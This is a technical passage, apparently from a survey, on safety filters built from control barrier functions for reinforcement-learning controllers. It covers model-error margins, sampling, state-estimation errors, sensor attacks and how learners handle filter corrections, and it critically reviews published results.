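Here k* lists the kernel values between x and each measured state, K holds those between all pairs of measured states, and σ_n² is the variance of the measurement noise. The predicted variance at x is k(x, x) before any measurements, and measurements at states similar to x reduce it. Measurements at very different states hardly change it because their kernel values with x are near zero.

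For a linear barrier h = p·x + q, the filter then requires

p·(f(x) + g(x)u + μ(x)) + q − k_δ|p|ᵀσ(x) ≥ (1 − η)h(x)

apart from the slack. The vector |p| contains the absolute values of the entries of p, and σ(x) contains one standard deviation for each state variable. The subtracted term is the most by which h can fall short of its predicted value if every component of d lies within k_δ standard deviations of its estimate. Cheng and colleagues give k_δ = 2 as the choice for 95% confidence.

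To see how the margin shrinks, take the pendulum at 0.9 rad and 1 rad/s again, this time with the correct f and g. Suppose the standard deviation of the unknown change in angle is 0.05 rad before any data arrive, the measurement noise is 0.02 rad, and the estimate itself stays at zero. Repeated measurements at this state have the following effect:

| Measurements | σ (rad) | Margin 2σ (rad) | Torque must be at most |
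|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 | −17.3 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.037 | −8.9 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.013 | −5.6 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.004 | −4.5 |

Without data, no permitted torque meets the condition, because the motor's torque limit is −15. The same is true for any margin above 0.083 rad, and the filter then has to relax the condition with a slack variable. With a smaller margin, some permitted torque meets the condition, but the controller still can't use all of the safe region. A policy that always pushes towards the boundary ends up margin/η away from it, which is 0.025 rad after ten measurements.

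The learner gathers data only in the states it visits, so the margin stays wide elsewhere. Fitting the GP requires inverting a matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so Cheng and colleagues use only the latest batch of about 1,000. The margin can therefore widen again in states the policy has stopped visiting, because they drop out of the data. *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (2020) describes an exploration controller that deliberately chooses informative paths inside a region where the current policy is known to be stable. The updated GP then supports a larger region.

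More data may not correct all of the model error in the pendulum test. The term d depends only on the state, but a wrong mass and length also change the effect of the torque. At 0.9 rad and a torque of 10, the nominal model's error in the next angle is about 0.056 rad, of which 0.048 comes from the torque. The GP fits this part as if it depended only on the state, so when the policy later applies a different torque in the same state, the estimate is off by an amount that σ need not cover. The filtered learners still stayed inside the region in simulation, but the theorem does not account for this error.

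### Probability per step and per run

Cheng and colleagues state that if the program always has a solution without slack, the system stays in the safe region with probability 1 − δ. Their δ comes from a confidence interval at a single state, but their proof uses this interval at every step. If the steps were independent, a 95% interval would hold at all 200 steps of a run with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

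The real probability could be much higher, because d is a fixed function and its errors at neighbouring states tend to be correlated. If all 200 states were practically the same, the probability would still be 95%. Errors that raise h are harmless, and counting only those that lower it gives about 97.7% per step and 1% over 200 independent steps. An error outside the interval does not always cause an accident either, since the state leaves the region only if the error exceeds the margin by more than (1 − η)h. The absence of accidents in simulation is therefore compatible with an interval that occasionally fails, but it does not establish the probability in the theorem.

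One repair divides the permitted failure probability among the steps. This works because the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. A permitted failure probability of 5% over 200 steps allows 0.00025 per step, which raises k_δ from 2 to about 3.7. Covering 1,000 training episodes of that length raises k_δ to about 5.2. In the pendulum example, after one measurement, a margin of 3.7 standard deviations still leaves a permitted torque, but a margin of 5.2 does not.

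This sum still treats the visited states as if they had nothing to do with the model's errors. In a feedback loop, d itself helps to determine the path, so the system may drift towards the states where the model is worst. A bound that holds over the whole region at once avoids the difficulty:

|d(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every x in the region, with probability 1 − δ

If this bound holds, it holds along every path, and the proof by Cheng and colleagues then gives the probability they state. But finitely many measurements cannot establish the bound without an assumption about how d behaves between the measured points.

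A bound L on how fast d can change is one such assumption, though knowing L is harder than using it. The engineer lays a grid over the region, divides δ among the grid points, and adds a term for the change within a cell. With 100 points per dimension, the multiplier is about 4.6 for a two-dimensional state and only about 10.6 for a twelve-dimensional one, because the tails of the normal distribution fall off quickly.

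The other common assumption is that d belongs to the family of functions generated by the kernel and has a norm of at most B in that family. A large norm means the function varies a lot. The multiplier is then B plus a term that grows with the information in the data. Cheng and colleagues cite two earlier methods that use bounds of this kind, the safe model-based RL of Felix Berkenkamp and co-authors (2017) and the predictive controller of Torsten Koller and co-authors (2018). Data can show that B or L is too small but cannot confirm that it is large enough. When a robot's foot strikes the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly, and there may be no useful value for either constant.

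### A linear model in lifted coordinates

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, drop the nominal model and learn the whole dynamics from data. They extend the state x to a longer vector z that contains the original variables and 32 bell-shaped functions of them, and fit a linear model

z(next) ≈ Az + Bu

to 10,000 transitions from random actions. This is a Koopman model, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who showed that nonlinear motion becomes linear when described through sufficiently many functions of the state, in general infinitely many. With a barrier that is linear in z, the discrete-time condition is linear in the action, so the filter remains a QP.

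A finite list of functions leaves an error. Kushwaha and Biron measure how far the model misses the next value of h on 2,000 further transitions and take the 95th percentile of these misses as a margin ρ:

h(Az + Bu) ≥ (1 − η)h(z) + ρ

If the prediction error never exceeds ρ, the true next value of h is at least (1 − η)h, and the usual safety proof applies. Unlike the GP margin, ρ is the same in every state and does not shrink during training.

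Conformal prediction can attach a probability to ρ without assuming a normal distribution. Suppose the next miss is exchangeable with the 2,000 recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 2,001 values is equally likely. Then it exceeds the 1,901st smallest recorded miss with probability at most 5%. The experiments used the ordinary 95th percentile, which is nearly the same number. But exchangeability is a strong requirement, because the recorded transitions come from random actions and the trained policy visits other states. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that the condition generally fails during learning.

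The paper also calculates what a guarantee for a whole run would require. With 1,000 steps, two barriers and a permitted failure probability of 2%, each check may fail at most once in 100,000 times, which requires about 100,000 recorded prediction errors. With only 2,000, the conformal rule returns an infinite margin. The paper describes the constraint as "trivially satisfied" in this case, but no action could satisfy it.

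The experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards randomness in the policy. Kushwaha and Biron compared the filtered learner with plain SAC and with two versions of SAC that penalise violations, one with a fixed penalty weight and one with an adjustable weight. The tasks were a pole on a cart with a position limit, a planar quadrotor with a minimum altitude, and two simulated running robots with a speed limit. The figures are means over three training runs, and violations are measured as a share of time steps.

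| Task | Margin ρ | Violations: filter | Violations: plain SAC | Violations: better penalty method | Return: filter | Return: plain SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, balancing | 0.0009 | 0% | 23.0% | 20.4% | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Cart, tracking | 0.0009 | 0% | 35.0% | 18.3% | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 195.5 | 196.0 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 0.4% | 12.5% | 0.7% | 170.6 | 195.8 |
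| Walker | 0.698 | 37.0% | 77.8% | 3.3% | 2,607 | 3,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 82.8% | 97.9% | 97.7% | 2,290 | 7,741 |

The filter did well on the cart. On quadrotor tracking, it had far fewer violations than plain SAC, but the fixed penalty nearly matched the filter's violation rate, at 0.7%, and had a higher return of 192.7. On Walker, the adjustable penalty had far fewer violations than the filter and a slightly higher return, even though it limits only the expected cost.

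The running robots on which the filter failed also had large margins. When the robot is within the speed limit, the predicted next value of h must be at least ρ, which the motors often cannot achieve. The constraint also seems hard to meet when h is well below zero, although Kushwaha and Biron argue that any action then meets it and the filter switches off. In their results, the lowest h on Walker was −7.81, and with η = 0.9 the condition then requires the next h to be at least −0.08. The robot would have to lose almost all its excess speed in one step, so slack has to absorb the difference. Whether the filter switches off or relies on slack, it gives no guarantee. An engineer can anticipate the problem by measuring ρ before training.

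Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The cart's limits are ±0.2 m, so the smaller of its two margins cannot exceed 0.2, but the paper gives a minimum barrier value of 1.94. On the running robots, each unfiltered method's violation rate equals its cost divided by 1,000. By the same calculation, the filter's costs of 66 on Walker and 191 on HalfCheetah would give rates of 6.6% and 19.1%, far below those in the table. The adjustable penalty still does better on Walker by either measure, but the size of the filter's failure there and the perfect record on the cart are both uncertain.

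### Safety between samples

A digital controller computes an action and holds it for a sampling period T, so a continuous-time condition that is satisfied at the sampling instant may fail before the next one. For example, the car 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s has 2 m of margin, and with a gain of 4 the condition allows it to coast. The margin shrinks at 8 m/s and is gone after 0.25 s. If the filter runs only every 0.3 s, the next check comes too late for braking to prevent a collision.

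The discrete-time condition makes the next sampled state safe, but the path between two samples can leave the region and return. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, close this gap with a constant m:

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η)h(x_t) + m

This is the linear case of their definition, which requires m to be large enough that if the value is at least m at the end of a period, no violation occurred during that period.

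A bound on the second derivative of h gives a suitable margin m. If a run starts with h ≥ m, the condition keeps h ≥ m at every later sample. Between two samples, h dips at most AT²/8 below the straight line joining them, where A is the largest size of the second derivative and T is the sampling period, so m = AT²/8 is enough. The pendulum's angular acceleration is at most 60 rad/s², so with T = 0.05 s the margin is 0.019 rad. Halving the period cuts the margin to a quarter. A bound on speed alone is much cruder. It gives a margin of MT/2, where M is the top speed, which is 0.1 rad for M = 4 rad/s.

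This margin is added to the one for model error. Cheng and colleagues did not need it in their pendulum simulation, because the simulated pendulum moves in steps of 0.05 s and has no motion in between. A real pendulum also moves between steps, so it would need the margin.

### Wrong state estimates

So far the filter has received the exact state, but in practice it receives an estimate computed from sensor readings. Suppose the car's range sensor always overstates the distance to the wall by 1 m. The filter keeps the estimated margin, h + 1, above zero, so the true margin h can fall to −1 m and the car can hit the wall at up to 2.8 m/s. Learning the model does not reveal the fault, because the measured distance still shrinks at exactly the rate the model predicts and every transition gives d = 0.

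Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treat an error in the estimate as an error in the action, because the controller applies the action meant for the estimated state. An action error of size e lowers ḣ by at most ‖w‖e, where w = gᵀ∇h as before. Their condition therefore asks for more than the ordinary one:

∇h·(f + gu) + α(h) ≥ γ₁‖w‖ + γ₂‖w‖²

The term γ₁‖w‖ compensates for action errors up to γ₁, so the system stays in the original region. If the error e is larger, the quadratic term limits the shortfall in the condition to (e − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). For example, with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, e = 1.4 and α(h) = h, the system stays in the slightly larger set h ≥ −0.04.

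The filter can run without an error bound, which is needed only to determine which of these guarantees applies. A given sensor error causes a larger action error when the controller's output changes more sharply with the state. The controller includes the policy, so a neural network whose output jumps between nearby states tolerates less sensor error. Raising γ₁ and γ₂ helps only up to a point, because it also makes the filter more sensitive. In a simulated corridor, the ordinary filter violated the limits with an error of just 0.1, chosen to make the robot seem safer than it was. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, the robot stayed safe but kept near the middle and no longer followed its path. If the motors had no limits, the robust condition could be met whenever the ordinary one could, but real motors have limits, so the designer has to check that the robust condition can still be met.

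An earlier approach, in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), subtracts the largest drop in the barrier condition that a known error bound allows. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. Part of the subtracted drop grows with the size of the action. Where the motors have little influence on h, a stronger action may therefore increase the drop by as much as it improves the condition, so that no action meets the condition. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that for this reason a system can have an ordinary barrier function but no measurement-robust one.

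A filter can instead require an action that is safe for every state the robot might be in. Near an obstacle, this can leave the robot unable to choose a direction, because it would need to steer left in some of those states and right in others. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) use the worst case only for the part of the safety condition that does not contain the action, and the state estimate for the rest. After solving the optimization program, the controller can check whether the chosen action is safe for all possible states. In a second version, they replace the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which they train to imitate the calculation and then adjust on simulated runs. This version is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee.

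In simulation, a quadrotor flew past an obstacle 1,000 times at each noise level. At the 0.3 level, it collided in 17.7% of flights with the ordinary filter and in 3.8% with a version of Nanayakkara and colleagues' filter with both parameters set to 1. It had no collisions with either new filter. It also had none with the filter that guards against every possible state, but with that filter it failed to reach the goal in time in 2% of flights, and each step took 45 ms, compared with 0.57 ms for the neural network.

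On a four-legged robot, the ordinary filter was safe in 7 of 10 trials and the learned one in all 10. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and its estimate had an added sideways error of 15 cm. With so few trials, all three collisions would happen with the ordinary filter about one time in ten even if the two filters were equally good. The 1,000 simulated flights are stronger evidence, although both tests rely on a known bound on the estimation error.

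### Attacked sensors

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, assume that an attacker can falsify the readings of at most s of p sensors, by any amount, and that the noise on the other sensors is bounded. For every group of p − s sensors, their filter for drones computes the candidate states that would explain the group's recent readings. At least one group is free of attack, so the true state is among the candidates. The filter then looks for an action that meets the barrier condition for every candidate state.

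Staying safe when up to s sensors may be falsified requires redundancy. The remaining sensors must still determine the state after any s are removed. If they can do so after any 2s are removed, the true state can be identified when there is no noise. Two range sensors, one of them falsified, leave two possible distances, and a car has to brake for the shorter. With three, the two correct readings agree, so the false one can be rejected. The number of sensor groups to check grows quickly, from 8 for one attack on 8 sensors to 15,504 for five attacks on 20. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this work by computing cautious bounds on the barrier condition directly from past readings and actions.

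The drone filter uses a linear model of horizontal flight and relies on the autopilot to handle the rest. The sampled-data design of Tan and colleagues extends the idea to nonlinear systems with a known model and noise-free sensors. In *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) train a neural network as the barrier function for robots with faulty sensors.

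The guarantee for drones assumes that the program always has a solution. An attacker can try to prevent this by making two states that require opposite actions both seem plausible, such as one near the left edge of the permitted area and one near the right. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that under some attacks no controller can rule out a violation. When their program has no solution, the drone is told to stop and hover, which is reasonable inside a fenced area but impossible for an aircraft that must keep moving to stay in the air.

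## How the learner takes account of the filter's corrections

When a safety filter changes an action, the reward and the next state result from the changed action, but the learning algorithm adjusts the policy that proposed the original one. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a driving policy that proposes to steer into an obstacle while the filter steers the car around it. If the learner then looks for improvements near the original proposal, it refines a policy that the car has never followed and that would have caused a crash.

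In the earlier braking example, the car is 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s, and the filter requires braking of at least 3 m/s². If the policy proposes 0, 1 or 2 m/s², the car brakes at 3 m/s² and earns the same reward. A learner that judges proposals by their results therefore gets no signal to move the policy towards 3 m/s². The result changes only if exploration noise pushes a proposal above 3 m/s².

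A learner can correctly treat the filter as part of the car and look for the policy that does best with the filter switched on. But it gets little information in states where the filter often acts, and the policy it finds may be useless without the filter.

### RL-CBF: carrying corrections forward

RL-CBF, the method of Cheng and colleagues, builds each correction into the next version of the controller. The executed action is a sum of three parts:

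u = u_RL + u_prev + u_new

Here u_RL is the policy's action, u_prev is the sum of the corrections from all earlier rounds of training, and u_new is the correction that the filter makes now. In the first episode u_prev is zero, and the controller is an ordinary policy with a filter. Every later episode goes through these steps:

1. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the rewards of earlier episodes.
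2. The program fits a second neural network to the recorded corrections, so that the network predicts u_prev from the state.
3. At each time step, the program samples u_RL from the policy, adds the network's u_prev, and solves the QP for the smallest u_new that makes the total safe.
4. The machine carries out the total. The program records the transition, along with u_prev + u_new as the new sum of corrections.
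5. At the end of the episode, the program refits the Gaussian process model of the error.

Suppose the car's policy proposes braking at 1 m/s² in the first episode and the filter adds 2. In the next episode u_prev is 2 in that state, so an unchanged proposal of 1 gives a total of 3, and the filter adds nothing. Exploration noise then varies the braking around 3 instead of 1. About half of these variations reach the brakes unchanged and earn different rewards, which the learner can compare. If an update lowers the proposal to 0.5, the total drops to 2.5, the filter adds 0.5, and the recorded sum of corrections rises to 2.5.

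The second network saves computation. Each past correction depended on what the policy proposed at the time, so calculating u_prev exactly would require every earlier version of the policy. After 100 rounds, the controller would have to store about 100 old networks and solve about 100 QPs in sequence at every step. With the approximation, it stores two networks and solves one QP. DDPG-SOSP, a 2022 method, keeps this three-part controller but replaces the QP with a sum-of-squares program.

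The network predicts one correction per state, but the actual correction also depended on the exploration noise. If the filter requires braking of at least 3 m/s², the policy's average braking is exactly 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about half the samples fall below 3 and need correcting. The average correction is then 0.2 m/s², even though the average braking needed none. A network fitted to these data makes the car brake slightly harder than necessary. The filter corrects the network's errors only when they are dangerous, so the policy has to learn to offset the extra braking.

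### Safety and performance after the approximation

The safety guarantee holds no matter how badly the second network predicts u_prev, because the filter checks the total action and the QP adds whatever correction the barrier condition requires. As before, the guarantee depends on a valid barrier, enough motor power, and a model error within the assumed bounds.

Cheng and colleagues also prove a bound on performance for one learning algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). TRPO limits how far the policy's distribution of actions may move in a single update. Let J be the expected return, π_{k−1} the controller that ran in the previous round, and π_k the new controller without its current correction. If the controller uses the exact sum of corrections, then

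J(π_k) ≥ J(π_{k−1}) − 2λγδ/(1 − γ)²

where δ is TRPO's limit on the change. To find λ, one asks in each state how much more return the new policy's actions would bring on average than the old policy's, and takes the largest of these differences in absolute value.

The bound limits how much an update can reduce the return, but only loosely. With γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800. Even with λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows the return to fall by about 20 in one update, while a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted return of only 100.

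The bound may not hold once the second network is added, because it relies on the search starting from the controller that ran last time, and an imperfect copy of the corrections moves that starting point. The bound also leaves out u_new, even though the machine carries it out. Cheng and colleagues consider this a minor gap because u_new quickly shrinks to zero as the rest of the controller learns to stay in the safe region. Their pendulum results support this, but the theorem does not imply it.

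### The pendulum and the line of cars

Cheng and colleagues combined RL-CBF with TRPO and with DDPG, and compared each version with the same algorithm without a filter. The pendulum test, with its 40% error in mass and length, required holding the pendulum upright with little speed and torque. Both filtered learners came close to the best possible score very quickly and stayed within 1 radian throughout. Plain TRPO and DDPG went far outside this limit while they learned. They reached an equally good controller only some of the time, and more slowly.

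Under the first policy, the pendulum moved to the edge of the safe region and stayed there, because the policy was poor and the filter corrected its actions only as much as safety required. Under the last policy, the pendulum quickly reached the upright position, and the filter's correction was zero. The policy was not necessarily safe by itself, however, since the action still included the second network's output.

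In the other test, five cars follow one another on a straight road and the learner controls the acceleration of the fourth. It observes the position, speed and acceleration of all the others. Its model of its own car leaves out drag, its models of the drivers in front and behind are inaccurate, and every car's acceleration includes random noise. The reward penalises fuel use, which Cheng and colleagues measure as speed times positive acceleration. It also subtracts 500 divided by the gap in metres whenever a neighbouring car is within 3 m, so at a gap of 2 m the penalty is 250 per step. The filter enforces a minimum gap of 2 m.

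Neither filtered learner violated the minimum gap in these simulations. Without the filter, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training, despite the heavy penalty for close following. TRPO learned faster and scored higher with the filter than without it, though plain TRPO matched it in some runs.

Neither version of DDPG learned to drive well, though the one with the filter scored better. Plain DDPG did so badly that Cheng and colleagues left it out of their plot of rewards. They do not explain the failure, but the filter cannot be the only cause, since DDPG also failed without it. The result shows that the filter can keep a car safe even when the learner makes little progress, which matters for training on real machines.

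These experiments do not show how much the carried-over corrections contribute. The filtered learners had a filter, a model, a Gaussian process and the second network, all of which the baselines lacked. Confining the pendulum to 1 radian either side of upright also makes the search smaller, with or without the network. The reported experiments do not include a learner with the same filter but no u_prev, which would be needed to isolate the network's effect.

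### Gradients through the filter

An actor-critic algorithm such as DDPG can handle the two actions in several ways, one of which is to train the critic on the proposed action. The critic then learns how good each proposal is when the filter is on. For the braking car, its estimate is the same for all proposed braking below 3 m/s², so the actor has no gradient to follow there.

Training the critic on the executed action teaches it the effects of braking correctly, but only for actions that the filter permits. To evaluate a proposal of 1 m/s², which the filter forbids, the critic has to extrapolate. If lighter braking earned more reward among the permitted actions, the critic may assign an even higher value to 1 m/s², and the actor's proposals then move further into the forbidden range.

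The actor can avoid this by asking the critic about the filtered action instead, and working out how that action changes with the proposal. With a single active constraint, differentiating the formula for the filtered action gives

∂u/∂u_RL = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²

where w, as before, lists how strongly each motor raises the barrier. For a machine with two motors and w = (2, 1), changing the proposal by (1, −2) changes the executed action by the same amount, because this direction does not affect the barrier. Changing it by (2, 1) has no effect at all, since the filter adjusts its correction to compensate. The learner can therefore improve the part of the action that has no bearing on safety, but it still gets no signal to propose safer actions. For the car, which has one brake, the derivative is simply zero.

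*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) supplies the missing signal by adding a penalty to the usual objective of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that, like TRPO, keeps each update small. The penalty is on the squared distance between the policy's average action and the filtered action. In the car example, with no exploration noise, a proposal of 1 m/s² that the filter corrects to 3 m/s² has a penalty of 4, which falls to zero as the proposal approaches 3 m/s².

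Their filter also has a slack variable that allows more violation where an ensemble of networks disagrees about safety. With a the direction in which the action raises predicted safety, σ the disagreement and λ the penalty weight on the slack, the filter makes only part of the full correction:

‖a‖²/(‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

If ‖a‖² = 4 and σ²/λ = 1, the filter makes 80% of the correction, and 20% of any change in the proposal along a reaches the machine. The gradient along a is then no longer zero, but the action falls short of the barrier condition.

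This learner succeeded more often than both plain PPO and PPO with a different learned barrier in simulations of a four-legged robot on flat and uneven ground, with random action noise or sudden pushes. The comparison changes both the barrier and the training method, so it does not isolate the extra penalty's effect. Ju and colleagues also credit an earlier soft actor-critic method by Yousef Emam and co-authors (2022) with building a barrier layer into the learner.

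A learner can also adjust the constraint. In *Differential High Order Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Xia and colleagues (2025) put neural networks into a high-order barrier condition and train them together with the policy to increase long-term reward and avoid abrupt changes in the filtered action. Without a restriction on the networks' outputs, the condition could require more than the motors can deliver. Kong and colleagues therefore calculate a set of values for the outputs and prove that the QP always has a solution while the outputs stay in that set. They tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles.

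### Rewards for meeting the barrier condition

Changing the reward is simpler than differentiating through a filter, and it works with any RL algorithm. A designer can subtract a multiple of the squared correction from the reward. For the braking car, proposals of 0, 1 and 2 m/s² would then lower the reward by 9, 4 and 1 units. The penalty need not make the best policy worse, because a policy that proposes safe actions receives no penalty. During training, though, exploration noise makes some proposals unsafe, and the penalty then pushes the policy away from the boundary.

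The reward can also measure how well the proposed action meets the barrier condition, which requires no filter. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) uses such a reward for simulated small-scale vehicles at a four-way intersection, where the many coupled constraints make a filter computationally demanding. The penalty is zero if an action meets the condition. Otherwise it grows in proportion to the shortfall until it reaches 1 at a chosen threshold.

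Xu and Alrifaee compared this reward with one based on distances and another based mainly on the time to collision. Over 60 seconds, the test score adds 1 for each vehicle that reaches its exit and subtracts 1 for each collision, with a further deduction for harsh driving. To see how much each policy would still depend on a filter, they computed the filter's corrections during the test and recorded their size, but let the vehicles carry out the unfiltered actions.

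| Safety reward based on | Mean score over all settings | Standard deviation over settings | Best score | Correction degree for the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The large differences in mean score depend partly on which settings Xu and Alrifaee tried. They tested nine values of the barrier reward's single safety parameter, and 20 or 24 combinations of the two parameters in each of the other rewards. Comparing the best scores is fairer, and the barrier reward's best is about 10% higher than that of the time-to-collision reward. The scores also don't show the number of crashes. Nine exits without a collision and 20 exits with 11 collisions would both score 9 before the deduction for harsh driving.

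A reward without a filter does not always work. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (*Guided by Guardrails*, 2025) penalised a simulated robot for differing from the filter's action near an obstacle, and the robot learned neither to reach its goal nor to avoid the obstacle. It kept losing points while it touched the obstacle. It earned a task reward only on reaching the goal, whereas Xu and Alrifaee's vehicles earned a small reward at every step for moving forward. A barrier reward encourages a robot to stay safe but does not guide it to its goal, so the robot may need a task reward that gives more guidance.

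### CBF-RL: filtering only during training

*CBF-RL*, by Lizhi Yang, Blake Werner and colleagues, combines a filter with a barrier reward during training and then removes the filter. The policy proposes a velocity, the closed-form filter corrects it, and the simulated robot carries out the corrected velocity. With ψ again the left side of the barrier condition for the proposal, the safety reward is a multiple of

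min(ψ, 0) + exp(−‖u_RL − u‖²/σ²) − 1

The first term decreases linearly as the proposal falls further short of the condition. The rest depends on the size of the correction and never drops below −1. With σ = 0.5, as in the navigation test, this part is −0.15 for a correction of 0.2 and almost −1 for a correction of 2. Because it is almost flat for large corrections, only the linear term gives the learner a useful direction for improvement there. In that test, the linear term multiplied the shortfall by 100, while a collision carried a 1-point penalty, so a shortfall of 0.01 was penalized about as heavily as a collision.

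Yang and colleagues bound the error that comes from using the continuous-time condition in a simulation that moves in steps. If the robot's velocity equals its command and each step lasts Δt, then after k steps

h ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏh₀ − μ/(αΔt)

where h₀ is the starting margin and μ is the largest error from treating h as linear over one step. As Δt shrinks, μ shrinks faster, and the last term disappears. For a single round obstacle the linear approximation never overstates the new distance, so this error does no harm. But the theorem assumes a smooth h, and in the navigation test h is the smallest of the distances to several obstacles and walls. The filter considers only the nearest one, so a step away from it can bring the robot too close to another.

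In this test, a point-like robot crosses a plane with obstacles to reach a goal. Yang and colleagues trained four versions in 4,096 parallel simulations and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the share of layouts in which the robot succeeded.

| Training | Test with filter | Test without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
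| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than the one trained with no barrier method, which had experienced collisions in training. Adding the barrier reward to filtered training raised unfiltered success from 38.7% to 92.7%. The reward alone came within 0.8 points of that, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 layouts. Filtering during training prevented violations and sped up learning, but in this setting it did little to improve the finished policy.

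Training with both methods may have helped more under disturbances. When Yang and colleagues added random velocity errors with a standard deviation of 20% of top speed, the policy trained with both methods and run without a filter succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, while the policy trained with the reward alone fell to 87.6%. The choice of layouts can't explain a gap that large, although differences between training runs could account for some of it.

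The hardware tests used a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with no filter and no further training after the simulation. The policy set the positions of 12 leg joints 50 times a second. For walking among obstacles, the barrier treated the robot as a disc whose velocity the controller can choose, and a camera located the obstacles. The robot changed its velocity to avoid them even when commanded to walk into them.

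For stairs, the barrier was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot could not see the terrain and relied on sensing its own joints and movements. It climbed wooden steps 14 cm high, two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors, and steps 30 cm high. A policy trained without the barrier modifications caught its feet on the 30 cm steps and stumbled. The stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalised forces on the swinging foot, so the barrier may not account for all of the improvement. Yang and colleagues report no success rates for the hardware, so these tests show that the method can work but not how reliably.

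### Dependence on the filter

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues studied more directly what a policy learns under a filter. Their simulated robot moves at 0.2 m/s in an arena 1.5 m wide, and a soft actor-critic policy controls how fast it turns. The robot gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for touching the obstacle. A collision does not end the episode, so a robot that drives into the obstacle keeps losing points, much as a real robot might keep taking damage. The filter acts only when the robot is within a set distance of the obstacle, and it can turn the robot and slow it down. The researchers repeated each training method with 10 random seeds.

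Without a barrier method, the learner in Guerrier and colleagues' experiments never learned to reach the goal. With the filter on, it reached its best score after about one million of the five million training steps. When they switched the filter off, this policy drove into the obstacle because the critic gave high values to positions inside the obstacle when the robot faced the goal. The filter had kept the robot out of the obstacle, so the critic had almost no training data from there and extended the high values from the surrounding area.

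A further version reduced the filter's influence gradually. Near the obstacle the robot carried out the blend

βu_filter + (1 − β)u_RL

and the weight β fell to zero by the end of training. The robot first learned to reach the goal, as with the full filter, and then learned to avoid the obstacle as the protection weakened. By the end it had the highest possible score with or without the filter, and it had also learned to leave the obstacle after a collision. In ten runs on a real four-wheeled robot, using the policy from one of the seeds, the paths closely matched the simulated ones.

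The blend gives up safety during training. When the filter makes the smallest sufficient correction, its action only just meets the barrier condition, so mixing in any of the unsafe proposal violates it. If the braking car's policy proposes 1 m/s² and β is 0.9, the car brakes at 2.8 m/s² instead of the required 3. This is acceptable in simulation but defeats the purpose of the filter on a machine that has to learn in the real world. *CBF-RL* avoided most of the dependence on the filter with its barrier reward and kept the filter fully on throughout training, so the reward is the better choice when crashes during learning matter.

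Neither method guarantees that a policy will be safe once it runs without the filter. A filter whose conditions hold keeps the system safe on every path, including paths that never occurred in training, while the only evidence for an unfiltered policy's safety is test results. In the navigation test of *CBF-RL*, removing the filter from the policy trained with both methods raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Even if a policy passed all 1,000 tests, its failure probability could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and that bound would apply only to situations like those in the tests.

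Yang and colleagues argue that runtime filters are impractical on humanoids because computing power is limited and state estimates are noisy. Limited computing power is a weak objection to their own filter, which needs only a few multiplications per step. Noise is a stronger objection, because their policy receives several recent observations and can learn to allow for noise, whereas a simple filter uses only its latest estimate. Their filter also models the humanoid as a moving disc or a single foot, so it could not have guaranteed that the robot stays upright. Removing it therefore loses less than removing the filter from a pendulum with a well-known model. Where such a model exists, it is better to train with the barrier reward and keep the filter, which then rarely has to act.

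### Whether a filter lowers the best attainable reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that learning with a safety filter leads, in the long run, to the same performance as optimising directly under hard safety constraints, provided the filter prevents every unsafe action while restricting the learner as little as possible. A designer therefore doesn't need to remove such a filter for fear that it limits performance.

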